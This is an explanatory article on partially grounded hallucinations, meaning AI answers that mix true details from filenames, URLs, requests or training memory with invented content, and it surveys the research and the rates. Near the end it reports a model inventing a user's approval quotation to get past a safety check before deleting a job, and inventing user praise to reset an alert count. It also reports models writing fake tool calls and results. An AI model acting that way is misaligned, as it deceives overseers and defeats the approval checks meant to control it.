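# Partially grounded hallucinations and why a few true details make false answers persuasive

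## What is a partially grounded hallucination?

A partially grounded hallucination is an answer from an artificial intelligence (AI) model that combines details from the model's input with invented content and presents both in the same way. The input is everything the model receives before it answers: the question, any documents or images, the names of attached files, and the results of tools such as a web search. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and produce new text a few characters at a time. Many can also read images.

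A partially grounded hallucination is one kind of hallucination, which *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee et al., 2022) defines as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The word comes from psychology, where it means a perception that feels real but has no stimulus behind it. Computer vision researchers once used it approvingly for software that sharpened pictures or filled gaps in them. The survey also notes that hallucinated text appears to rest on real context, although it is hard to say what that context would be. In a partially grounded hallucination, some of that context exists, so the appearance is partly correct.

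A statement in an answer is grounded if the input supports it, even indirectly. The annotation rules in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images, allow "This is a street in Paris" when the Eiffel Tower stands in the background. They count "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach, because the sentence is more specific than the picture supports. A user's own words can also ground a statement. In *TEA-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots for emotional support, a program breaks each reply into small factual units and looks for each one in the user's earlier messages and earlier tool results.

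An answer is faithful when it agrees with the input it is supposed to be based on, and factual when it agrees with the world. An answer can be one without the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that receives a text dating the founding of Google to 2001 but answers 1998. That answer is factual, because Google was founded in 1998, but it is unfaithful to the text. If the model had copied 2001, its answer would have been faithful but wrong.

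### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

The usual way of sorting unfaithful content comes from research on automatic summaries of news articles. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called an error intrinsic when the model builds it from material in the input, and extrinsic when the model brings in material from elsewhere. One news article in their study reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan. One system's summary referred to "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This error is intrinsic because Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article, but nothing in it supports calling him a former mayor. Another system called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith, which is an extrinsic error because the name Nigel doesn't appear in the article.

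Most people now use Ji and colleagues' later wording of the split, in which intrinsic content contradicts the source and extrinsic content can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. If the source dates the approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2019, a summary that dates it to 2021 contains an intrinsic error. If the source does not mention Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, a sentence about them is extrinsic, whether or not the trials took place. Extrinsic additions can therefore be true, but more than 90% of them were wrong in the sample that Maynez and colleagues had people annotate. The systems of 2020 were much weaker than today's, so the figure is mainly a reason not to assume that an addition is harmless background knowledge.

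A true fragment is a detail that can be traced to something the model received or remembered and that is correct where the answer puts it. The Khan sentence also shows why a correct name alone doesn't meet this definition. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a repair method that replaced unsupported names in a summary with names found in the source. When the method chose the wrong name, it replaced an extrinsic error with an intrinsic one.

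More recently, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) redefined "extrinsic" in *HalluLens* as inconsistent with the model's training data, and kept "intrinsic" for content that is inconsistent with the input. They did so because people now often ask a model questions without supplying a document, which leaves the training data as the only source to compare the answers with. The older sense is more useful for answers about a particular file, because the training data has no bearing on what a private document contains.

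### An invented example

The following case is made up. A user uploads a file named "Hartwell_Board_Minutes_2026-03-12.pdf" to an AI assistant and asks for a summary of the minutes for Priya Shah, "our deputy chair, who missed the meeting". The text of the file fails to load. The model behind the assistant receives the filename and the request, and nothing else. The assistant answers:

"The minutes record the meeting of the Hartwell board on 12 March 2026, which deputy chair Priya Shah missed. The board approved a budget of $4.2 million by 7 votes to 2 and appointed a new finance chief. Its next meeting is on 16 April 2026."

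Researchers often check an answer like this by splitting it into atomic claims, short statements they can verify one at a time. This answer splits into ten claims.

| | Atomic claim | Origin | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The document is a set of minutes. | Filename and request | True fragment |
| 2 | The organisation is Hartwell. | Filename | True fragment |
| 3 | The body that met was the board. | Filename | True fragment |
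| 4 | The meeting took place on 12 March 2026. | Filename | True fragment |
| 5 | Priya Shah is the deputy chair. | Request | True fragment |
| 6 | Priya Shah missed the meeting. | Request | True fragment |
| 7 | The board approved a budget of $4.2 million. | Nothing in the input | Invented content |
| 8 | The vote was 7 to 2. | Nothing in the input | Invented content |
| 9 | The board appointed a new finance chief. | Nothing in the input | Invented content |
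| 10 | The next meeting is on 16 April 2026. | Nothing in the input | Invented content |

The user supplied all six true fragments, so the user learns nothing from them. The user wanted to know what the board did, and only the four invented claims address that. These claims are extrinsic in the older sense because nothing in the filename or the request contradicts them, including the budget of $4.2 million.

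If the board really had approved that sum, the claim would be factual by luck but still unfaithful, since the model had no basis for it. Conversely, if somebody had mistyped the date when saving the file, the assistant's first sentence would be faithful to the filename but false about the meeting. The example assumes that the filename is right.

### Why the whole answer has to be judged

The first sentence of the Hartwell summary is accurate, and the other two are entirely invented. On their own, those two would be an ordinary fabrication. Together, the three sentences form a partially grounded hallucination. The first is right about the organisation, the date and the deputy chair's absence, which implies that the assistant had the minutes, so the figures that follow seem to come from the minutes too.

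Most formal definitions classify the answer as a whole. Maynez and colleagues count a summary as hallucinated if it contains any span of words that the document does not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to the atomic claims in an answer. Each claim is judged true, false or unknown against a reference world, which is whatever counts as the truth for the task (a document, a database, the state of a web page), using a policy for settling conflicts between sources. The answer is hallucinated if at least one claim is false. In one of the paper's examples, an answer states that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels about alienation and surrealism. Murakami does write such novels, but Jon Fosse won the prize. No document was supplied, so the true detail comes from the model's memory.

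Under this rule, whether the Hartwell summary counts as a hallucination depends heavily on the reference world. If the reference is the real minutes, the four invented claims are false, barring a lucky guess. If it is only the filename and the request, the claims are "unknown", and the summary would pass because Liu and colleagues advise against automatically treating unknown claims as hallucinations. If the reference includes the state of the session, the summary fails, because an assistant that offers a summary implies that it had a text to summarise.

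Practical labelling rules also disagree about whether an unsupported claim counts as a hallucination before anyone shows it is false. The labelling instructions in *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) count a whole answer as hallucinated if it makes one unsupported claim, but do not count omissions. The Hartwell summary makes four such claims. The instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) forbid the label when the only complaint is that some content is missing from the reference answer. An auditor must find a contradiction or a specific false detail, and nobody could show that the budget figure is false without obtaining the minutes. The stricter rule fits partially grounded hallucinations better because the fault is asserting something without support, which is present before anyone finds the missing file.

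### How much of the input arrived

Liu and colleagues also separate the reference world from the model's view of it, which is the part the model can observe. That view can be empty, partial or complete, and the model should behave differently in each case.

In the missing-input case, the model never received the material it was asked about, as in the Hartwell example. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports tests for this in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a document describing the model and its evaluations. The card distinguishes factual hallucinations, which concern the outside world, from input hallucinations, which concern what the model has been given. One test uses 500 prompts that lack necessary context. Each has an unfilled placeholder in a template, refers to an earlier conversation that never happened, or names an attachment that is absent. Anthropic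 expects an honest model to acknowledge the gap and ask for the missing material. When the missing material is an image and the model confidently describes it anyway, the result is called a mirage.

In the partial-input case, the model receives only some of the content it needs. For example, the first page of the Hartwell minutes might load but break off after the budget figure and before the vote. A good answer would report the budget and say where the text stops, while a partially grounded hallucination would make up a vote. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a real instance in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*. They uploaded several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked the model LLaMA 3.1 70B which temple in Japan Jobs's mentor had returned to. It named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs do not mention. Zhang and colleagues classify this as an "input-conflicting" hallucination, although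 the paragraphs do not contradict the answer. Ji and colleagues would have called it extrinsic.

Summarisation research started from the full-input case, in which the model receives all of the material and adds to it. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok in the United States and put reporters' questions to them. Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. Invented names and figures were rare. More often the tools described an article as "written for a general audience" when nothing in it indicated that, or presented a senator's opinion as fact. The sample is small and one author did all the annotation. Only Gemini processed every document directly. ChatGPT and NotebookLM retrieve passages, so some of their errors may belong to the partial-input case, in which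 the relevant page was in the collection but never reached the model.

The difference matters when checking an answer. In the full-input case, a checker can compare the answer with the source. When the input is missing, the checker has only a filename and a request, and these match every part of the answer they relate to.

### What it differs from

A wholly invented answer has no true details. If the Hartwell file had been called "scan_0047.pdf" and the user had typed only "summarise", the model would have had almost nothing to copy. A summary naming a company, a date and a budget would have been entirely made up, and the user could have rejected it at the first wrong name.

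The closest category in the literature is "partial hallucination". *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a benchmark of 827 questions in Arabic, uses the term for responses that answer the main question correctly and then add fabricated facts. The Hartwell example is the reverse, because its surrounding details are correct but its main answer is invented. Both mix grounded and invented claims, but a partial hallucination at least gives the reader the right answer to the question.

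True statements alone can also mislead. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) define "paltering" as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression", and treat it as a form of deception separate from stating falsehoods and from passively leaving things out. If the Hartwell assistant had stopped after its first sentence, every claim would have been true, but the user would still have believed that the file had loaded. "Paltering" describes only the effect here, because paltering among people involves intent and the example assumes none.

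Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, deliberately built misleading stories of this sort. They split accurate summaries of novels and television episodes into events, shuffled the events, and had a language model retell them in the new order as though each led to the next. In one example, a woman's outing with another man seems to provoke her partner's violence, though the violence came first. Each event happened, but the implied cause is false. Checking such a story claim by claim finds no errors. The same check on the Hartwell summary would show that the budget, the vote, the appointment and the date of the next meeting were false, if the checker had the minutes.

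## Where do the true details come from?

In the Hartwell example, the assistant copied all six true details from a filename and a short request. In other documented answers, the true details came from web addresses, damaged text, stray error messages or the model's training data. In most of these cases, the correct details show only that the model received a label or a fragment of the document.

### Words in a web address

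Many news sites put an article's date and headline in its web address, so the address alone reveals the subject. In early 2023 OpenAI's ChatGPT could not open web pages, but people who pasted in an address and asked for a summary often got one. The software developer Simon Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet*, showed where the summaries came from by making up four addresses and asking ChatGPT to summarise each "article".

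All four imitated the technology site Ars Technica, and none led to a real page. The first contained the words "Taylor Swift is secretly a panda", and ChatGPT declined to summarise it because it was fictional. The second had Swift discovering a new breed of panda. ChatGPT declined again, adding that Ars Technica does not publish fake news. The third was more believable, with Swift arguing for science education in March 2023, but ChatGPT treated that month as still in the future and declined. For the fourth, Willison kept the same words and changed the year to 2021. ChatGPT then described a tweet in which Swift supported science education during a science teachers' conference. It added that she had supported the March for Science and criticised politicians who deny climate change.

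The singer, the subject and the date came from the address, but the tweet and the conference did not. Willison later gave the 2021 address to GPT-4, a newer model, which described an opinion piece that Swift had supposedly written for Ars Technica. The two answers agree on the details in the address but on almost nothing else. No such article existed, so even those details were true only of the address. If the address belonged to a real article, the same process would give a correct subject and date followed by invented content.

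Willison wondered whether OpenAI had quietly added web access, because the first two refusals looked like the result of a search. ChatGPT was also wrong about its own abilities. When he pasted a link to a Google document that anyone could open, it asked for a "publicly accessible link", which it could not have opened either. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could read stored copies of pages, handled the fourth address better. It reported that the article was not available and offered other search results about Swift and science education.

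In 2024 Nilay Patel, an editor at the news site The Verge, gave ChatGPT the address of one of his own articles and received an entirely invented summary. ChatGPT had a browsing tool by then, but Willison pointed out in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* that The Verge had blocked the tool in its robots.txt file, which lists the automated visitors a site does not want. Both cases are now out of date. In August 2024 Willison added a note to his 2023 article saying that ChatGPT had gained the ability to browse.

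A chatbot that can browse the web may still not receive the text of a page. Mehrotra and Marchman (2024), in *Perplexity Is a Bullshit Machine*, investigated the AI search company Perplexity for the magazine WIRED, which had blocked the company's crawler. Asked about one WIRED story, Perplexity's chatbot stated that it ended with a drone following a man who had stolen truck tires. The story did include a drone and a thief, but the man had stolen an axe. The reporters also made a test page containing one sentence. Their server recorded no visit, and the chatbot produced a story about a girl named Amelia and a trail of glowing mushrooms. They inferred from server records that Perplexity probably rebuilt some articles from their web addresses and from extracts and metadata held by search engines. Perplexity's chief executive replied that the questions showed a misunderstanding of how the company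 works, but did not dispute the specifics.

A year later, in *Diabolus Ex Machina*, the writer Amanda Guinzburg (2025) published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. ChatGPT quoted lines she had never written.

A common reason for a missing text is that a failed download can look successful. A web server answers each request with a status code, and 200 means success. For *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) requested 7,293 pages in October 2026 with a simple program of the kind AI agents use. Of the pages that came back with status 200, 20.9% lacked their main content. Some contained only menus and a "Loading" message, while others were bot checks, error pages or the site's homepage. The true share may be a little lower, because a second review of a sample lowered the estimate for that part of the data from 25.5% to 20.0%. Zhang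 did not test what a model writes after such a download, but the model would have the page's address and perhaps a title, without the article.

### Filenames and metadata

A file's contents can fail to reach the model in much the same way. Ordinary text extraction returns nothing when a PDF is a scan, a fax or a photograph. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a Japanese university hospital's system that gives the model pictures of such pages instead. Without this step, a model might receive little more than the filename. A user of the search company Kagi reported a similar fault in *File attachment content inaccessible by AI*. The service turned long pasted texts into attachments, and the assistant received each file's metadata (such as its name, author or date) without its contents. The report is weak evidence about the cause, because the user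 had an AI model write the explanation.

Researchers who test image models guard against informative filenames. *Generalist Vision-Language Models for Fast Radio Burst detection* (2026) tested whether general-purpose models could recognise fast radio bursts, brief flashes of radio waves from space, in plots of telescope signals. If a filename had contained "FRB" or "NOISE", a model could have answered from the name without analysing the plot. The researchers therefore used names such as "sample_000000.png" and kept the correct labels in a separate list.

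Metadata can also be wrong. People mistype dates and reuse old files, and AI tools now write metadata too. In *Attys Beware*, Garrie, Deutsch and Ward Doran (2025) had several AI tools generate office documents, and every tool put false information into fields such as author, date and comments. Using forensic software, they also found made-up version histories, inaccurate time stamps and false hash values, the codes that investigators use to check whether a file has changed. The article gives no counts and does not name the tools. Some false entries identified the developer of the code that the tools used to create documents, so those entries may be a software library's default settings rather than something a model invented.

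Lawyers and courts often presume that these fields are correct because software has traditionally filled them in automatically. If an assistant repeats an invented author or date, its answer is false even though it matches the file's metadata.

### The user's own words

The request itself is often the largest source of correct details, and one study of references gives a rough measure of its effect. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search to write a reference for each of 931 papers. Each request gave the paper's title and first author, or both authors if there were two. The models got the first author's surname right in 90.7% of references and every author's surname right in 79.6%.

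Invention accounts for only part of that 11-point drop. Of the 310 references that passed the first check and failed the second, about a third had a shortened author list, and another 27% differed only in how they wrote a name. In 23%, the model had substituted the wrong people. For the newest papers, the model got the first author right 79.8% of the time and the page numbers right 41.4% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that author names are usually right because search results display them prominently. Another likely explanation is that the model could copy the name from the request. In either case, a correct surname is weak evidence that the page numbers are right.

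Users also supply true details when they paste in a text. In February 2026 Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a programmer whom an AI agent had apparently attacked in a blog post. Shambaugh, his blog and the dispute were real, but the story attributed to the blog quotations that he never wrote or said, as 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes. In a statement in Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled*, the reporter explained that he had pasted text into ChatGPT while ill and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words in his notes. He did not check the quotations against the blog. The statement does not make clear whether ChatGPT or the reporter first presented the paraphrase as quotation.

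### Cut-off and garbled text

When only part of a text reaches a model, that part can supply the true details. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tests this with AI agents, in which a model carries out a task by calling tools such as a database or a search engine. The researchers made the tools fail in eight ways, including cutting off the response just before the value the agent needs and replacing that value with nonsense such as "#Zx!!". As with Hartwell minutes that break off before the vote, the agent can correctly repeat what arrived and make up the missing value. The researchers also read the standard instructions in nine widely available agent frameworks and found that none specified what a model should do with a failed or unusable result.

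Damaged text that looks normal appears to be riskier than an obvious failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) varied only what a tool returned at a fixed point in the task. Misleading partial content led to far more fabrication than a message denying access. The paper calls the underlying behaviour "silent ingestion". The agent accepts faulty data the first time, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on that data. A cut-off response is usually reported as a success, so there is no failed call to retry.

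Agents did better when they noticed a visible failure. Those that repeated a failed call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of cases and reported the failure in 82.2%. The failures that are easiest to notice may also be the easiest to report, so this doesn't prove that repeating a call makes an agent honest.

*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* describes a system meant to keep such fragments away from the model. The system passes on the full text of an attachment or none of it. If the text is too long, the model has to open the file in a separate workspace and divide it up, or have another agent read it. The system avoids the common method of retrieving a few relevant passages because the model might then answer as if it had read the whole document. For forms, the system also instructs the model not to fill in unclear numbers or dates with plausible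 values.

### Error messages and leftovers in an agent's context

An agent's input, or context, also contains material that nobody meant it to use, such as error messages, old alerts and notes from earlier tasks. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal-assistant agent that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and messaged the results to its user. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures that triggered no automatic warning. Four ended in fabricated output, and Wu traces all four to polluted context, meaning text that had ended up where real content belonged.

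The clearest incident began in a nightly job that looked for common themes in about 290 saved notes. It went wrong in six steps:

1. A malformed character in text copied from the web interrupted the program while it was writing a request to a model, so the request broke off partway.
2. The receiving server rejected the incomplete request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The job's logging code printed this message to the program's normal output instead of the separate channel for errors.
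4. The next script treated everything on the normal output as findings from the notes, and saved the error messages as findings.
5. A second model call, with instructions to look for themes across the findings, received the error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.
6. The system sent this analysis to the user as a routine digest.

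The errors were real, but they had happened in the user's own system. The model attributed them to another company, much as the summary in Maynez and colleagues' study attributed the office of mayor to Sadiq Khan. Wu suggests that trouble on a platform was the most likely story to fit a set of error codes. The most important of several repairs was a one-line change that sent the log messages to the error channel.

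Another incident fits the definition of a partially grounded hallucination more closely. To enrich an evening digest, the system gave the model a list of research papers related to the user's project. The model inferred that the project had been released and announced a public release with a version number. The number was real and appeared in the project's internal change log, but there had been no release, and the model also made up a source label for the news. Wu blames the system's failure to mark where the added material came from.

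In another case, an automatic alert stayed in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software design, and the model answered with instructions for changing the computer's security settings. Weeks later, similar advice turned out to be relevant to a different fault. Wu still counts the answer as fabrication because the model had no basis for it at the time.

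The remaining incident supports the pattern less well. When the model behind a weekly review didn't respond, a simple backup script sent leftover headings as if they were the review. No model wrote that output, so the study has three clear cases of a model turning polluted context into false statements. The study also covers a single system, whose own operators, Wu and the AI model Claude, classified the incidents. Claude also drafted the paper. The study is good evidence that stray text can become a believable report, but it doesn't show how often this happens in other systems.

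### Training memory

When a user asks for references without supplying any documents, the correct parts of the answer often come from what the model learned in training. References are useful for studying where true details come from because a checker can look up the authors, title, journal and identifier separately.

For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write six literature reviews on mental health. They could find no matching work for 35 of the 176 references in the reviews, and 64 of the 141 real ones contained errors. The model had given a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that leads to a publication, for 33 of the fabricated references, and 21 of those codes led to real but unrelated articles. A reader who clicked on one would have reached a real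 paper and might have stopped checking.

The model fabricated 4 of 68 references on major depression, a heavily studied condition, but 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder, which has a much smaller literature. This difference fits the idea that the correct references came from memory. Among the real references, 21 of 141 had a wrong author list, while 51 of the 135 with a DOI had a wrong DOI. A wrong DOI is also much harder to spot than a wrong author list.

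In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted 100 fabricated references by what was wrong with them. They came from 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The detection company GPTZero had found the fabricated references with software, and its staff had checked each one.

| Ansari's class | What the reference contains | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | No overlap with any real work, by definition | 66 |
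| Partial attribute corruption | A mixture of real and invented fields | 27 |
| Identifier hijacking | A working identifier that leads to a different paper | 4 |
| Placeholder hallucination | Unfilled template text, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 |
| Semantic hallucination | A believable title that matches no real work | 1 |

One of the 27 mixed references gives the title of a real paper, "MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with multistep soft reasoning". The reference omits two of the paper's authors, adds a researcher who was not one, and gives the wrong conference and year.

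These counts understate how many references had real parts, because each reference has only one main class. Ansari also recorded a secondary feature for each, and for 29 this was a hijacked identifier, meaning one that belongs to another work. Together with the four in the table, that is about a third of the references. Even Ansari's first example of total fabrication, a reference credited to "John Smith and Jane Doe", names a real journal. Ansari classified all the references alone, and nobody knows which models produced them or how much the papers' authors changed them.

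Other work from 2026 describes the same mixing field by field. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) uses the term "author bricolage" when a model combines believable surnames from a discipline into an author list that matches no paper, and "venue laundering" when it pairs a plausible journal or conference with a title that never appeared there. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, separates title errors, such as replacing one technical term in a real title, from authorship errors, such as leaving out a real author. However, wrong fields alone do not prove fabrication. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 225 suspicious references in computing education papers, typically with a real title and authors that did not match it. The researchers treated these as candidates, and called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed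 to find it and some of its details were demonstrably false.

Models with web search still seem to rely partly on memory. Rao and Callison-Burch found that 92.7% of fields were correct for highly cited older papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. They attribute this gap to heavy reliance on memory, but famous papers are also easier to find online. GPT-5's training data predates both 2025 and 2026, yet its accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 to 34.6% for 2026, so part of the gap must come from search. More direct evidence of memory comes from 49 references that GPT-5 wrote without searching. All but one were for highly cited papers, and 85.1% of their fields were correct.

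A model can accurately reproduce a detail that was already false in its training data. Ansari found that one reference in the NeurIPS set, to a nonexistent paper called "Neuralrgb-d", had already appeared in an early version of another research paper, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a model learned the false reference from its training data and reproduced it, though a person could also have copied it by hand.

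## How often do models produce such answers?

To estimate how often partially grounded hallucinations happen, researchers put many similar requests to a model and count the bad answers. Their results range from about 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the model, what was missing, and whether the prompt implied that nothing was missing. None of the tests uses a representative sample of ordinary requests, so they are better for comparing models and situations than for predicting how often a particular user will encounter the problem.

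### Removing an image or breaking a tool

A missing-input test removes the image, file or tool result that a question depends on and records whether the model reports that it is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for two such tests. The first used CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. OpenAI removed every chart, so an honest model had to point out that there was none to read. OpenAI's older model o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time, and its successor, gpt-5-thinking, 9% of the time. In the second test, the models had to answer questions with broken web-browsing tools, and the rate of deceptive answers was 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking.

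OpenAI calls an answer deceptive when it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. An answer about a missing chart fits this description because it implies that the model looked at a chart.

Part of the improvement probably comes from the tests' similarity to the training. While training gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI removed important content from some requests, disabled the tools needed for others, and set impossible coding tasks. It rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do what was asked. The two missing-input tests recreate the first two situations. A third test uses impossible coding tasks, and on it the rate of deceptive answers fell from 47% to 17%.

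gpt-5-thinking mostly stopped describing missing charts, but it improved much less on AbstentionBench, a public benchmark of questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. It declined 53% of the questions that called for abstention, compared with 44% for the older o3.

A model's record on factual questions is also a poor guide to how it handles missing inputs. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions answered from memory, o3 gave a wrong answer 46% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 40%. Those rates are similar, but the two models differ more in how they respond when an attachment fails to load.

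### Anthropic's test of input hallucinations

Anthropic's test of input hallucinations uses two sets of 500 prompts. One is the missing-context set described in the first section. The other contains requests to run code, read a file, use a command line or query a database when no tool for the job is connected. An honest model should decline and explain that it lacks the tool.

Anthropic found in the transcripts that earlier Claude models had often written a fake tool call followed by a fake result. Claude Mythos Preview usually said it had no such tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run.

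The bars in the results chart must show the share of honest answers, although the caption describes them as hallucination rates. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party guide to the system card, also interprets them this way and gives the bars for Mythos Preview as 84.8% for missing tools and 93.8% for missing context. These are the highest bars on the chart, yet Anthropic states that Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate in both settings.

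At least one news article confused the rate of avoiding hallucinations with the rate of hallucinating. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% for missing tools and 91.8% for missing context, but calls these scores "input hallucination rates around 90 percent". The actual hallucination rates would be 10.5% and 8.2%. The article also compares the scores with OpenAI's figures of 5.8% and 10.9%, which measure the share of answers with incorrect information about the world.

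The same conversion gives Mythos Preview rates of 15.2% for missing tools and 6.2% for missing context. Older models did far worse with missing tools. Opus 4.6 invented a result for 74.0% of the prompts, Opus 4.5 for 64.9% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 for 38.2%.

These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Anthropic selected prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate. Anthropic notes that this raises the rate for Opus 4.6. It probably also raises the rate for similar models such as Opus 4.5, so the better result for Haiku 4.5 does not prove that smaller models are more honest. The prompts are likely to be harder for the newer models than a typical request with a missing attachment.

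Later in 2026 Anthropic reported the problem differently. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, includes input hallucination as one of several dozen scores from an automated audit. Input hallucination covers inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool results or the user's earlier messages. In the audit, one AI model puts the model under test through about 4,100 simulated sessions, and another scores the transcripts. Neither this card nor the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a separate section for the two prompt sets.

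Mythos 5.1 scored significantly better on this measure than earlier Claude models. However, the score doesn't measure how often input hallucinations occur, because the scoring model scores nearly every transcript on every measure, including those in which an input hallucination was unlikely to arise. Anthropic therefore advises using the scores mainly to compare models.

The same card describes two cases from Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal use. In one, Fable 5.1 was trying to delete a computing job, and a safety check required the user's explicit approval. The model satisfied the check with an invented quotation, which was partly grounded because the user had sent a message of approval in different words. In the other, the model was counting alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the count.

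Anthropic estimates that the first case belongs to a group of behaviours seen in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the second to a group seen in fewer than 0.001%. Both groups include other kinds of misbehaviour, and the monitoring can miss cases, so neither figure is a rate of input hallucination. The figures also come from routine monitoring, which finds a failure far less often than a test designed to provoke it.

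### Describing images that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested models from several companies on a wider range of missing images. Their benchmark, Phantom-0, contains 200 questions about images that do not exist, ten in each of 20 categories. The categories cover medicine, biology, other sciences, technical drawings, geography, art, everyday scenes and text in pictures. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?"

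The researchers sent each question without an image and didn't mention that one was missing. If a question could be read as a general one, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image." GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of answers that did neither.

On average across the categories, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025 and since replaced by newer models.

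The scoring could overcount or undercount mirages. GPT-5 checked for an admission or a sign of doubt, but not whether the answer described an image. A general explanation of how doctors recognise fractures would count as a mirage, while an answer that invented a fracture and added "but I may be wrong" would not.

Some of the published answers are clear examples of partially grounded hallucinations. The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro to analyse an MRI scan for signs of acute infarction (tissue death from a blocked blood supply). The model reported a large bright area on the left side of the brain and diagnosed a stroke. The type of scan and the suspected condition came from the question, but the model invented the findings.

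Other requests contained much less detail for the models to copy. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 said it was kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was heart muscle, and both added textbook details. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. As with Willison's made-up web address, two answers to the same request agree on little beyond what the request supplied.

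#### How the prompt changes the rate

Instructions meant to keep models accurate made the problem worse. Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with a type of instruction common in evaluations of image models: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most models then produced mirages for 90% to 100% of the questions. This is likely because the instruction implies that there is visual evidence to use.

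The researchers ran their main tests through the companies' programming interfaces, which developers use to build models into their own software. The models noticed missing images more often in the companies' consumer apps, perhaps because the apps have extra safeguards. That advantage disappeared when the researchers added the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt, which also sharply raised the mirage rate in the programming interfaces.

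The line imitates the metadata that software may add to a message when a user attaches a picture. If a program adds this metadata before checking that the upload worked, the model receives a false statement that the image is there. A user whose upload fails could then get a worse result than one who forgot to attach anything.

These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 9% for gpt-5-thinking, since GPT-5 was one of the models with a high mirage rate. Several differences could explain the gap. OpenAI tested a version that reasons before it answers, while Asadi and colleagues also ran some models with reasoning switched off or reduced. OpenAI's questions were all about charts, and the two groups used different rules for what counts as a failure. OpenAI had also trained the model on requests with missing images, which may have helped most with prompts like those in its own test. Neither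 publication shows which difference matters most, so the 9% is best read as a result for one kind of prompt rather than a general property of the model.

#### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues also examined what the mirages contained. They asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis, with separate prompts for a skin mole, a heart trace (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. They ran each prompt 200 times, each time with a different random seed, a number that changes the random choices a model makes as it writes.

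The answers leaned heavily towards disease. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common single outcomes, but diseases together outnumbered them in every version. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The "no diagnosis" group consisted of refusals, empty replies and answers noting that the image was missing.

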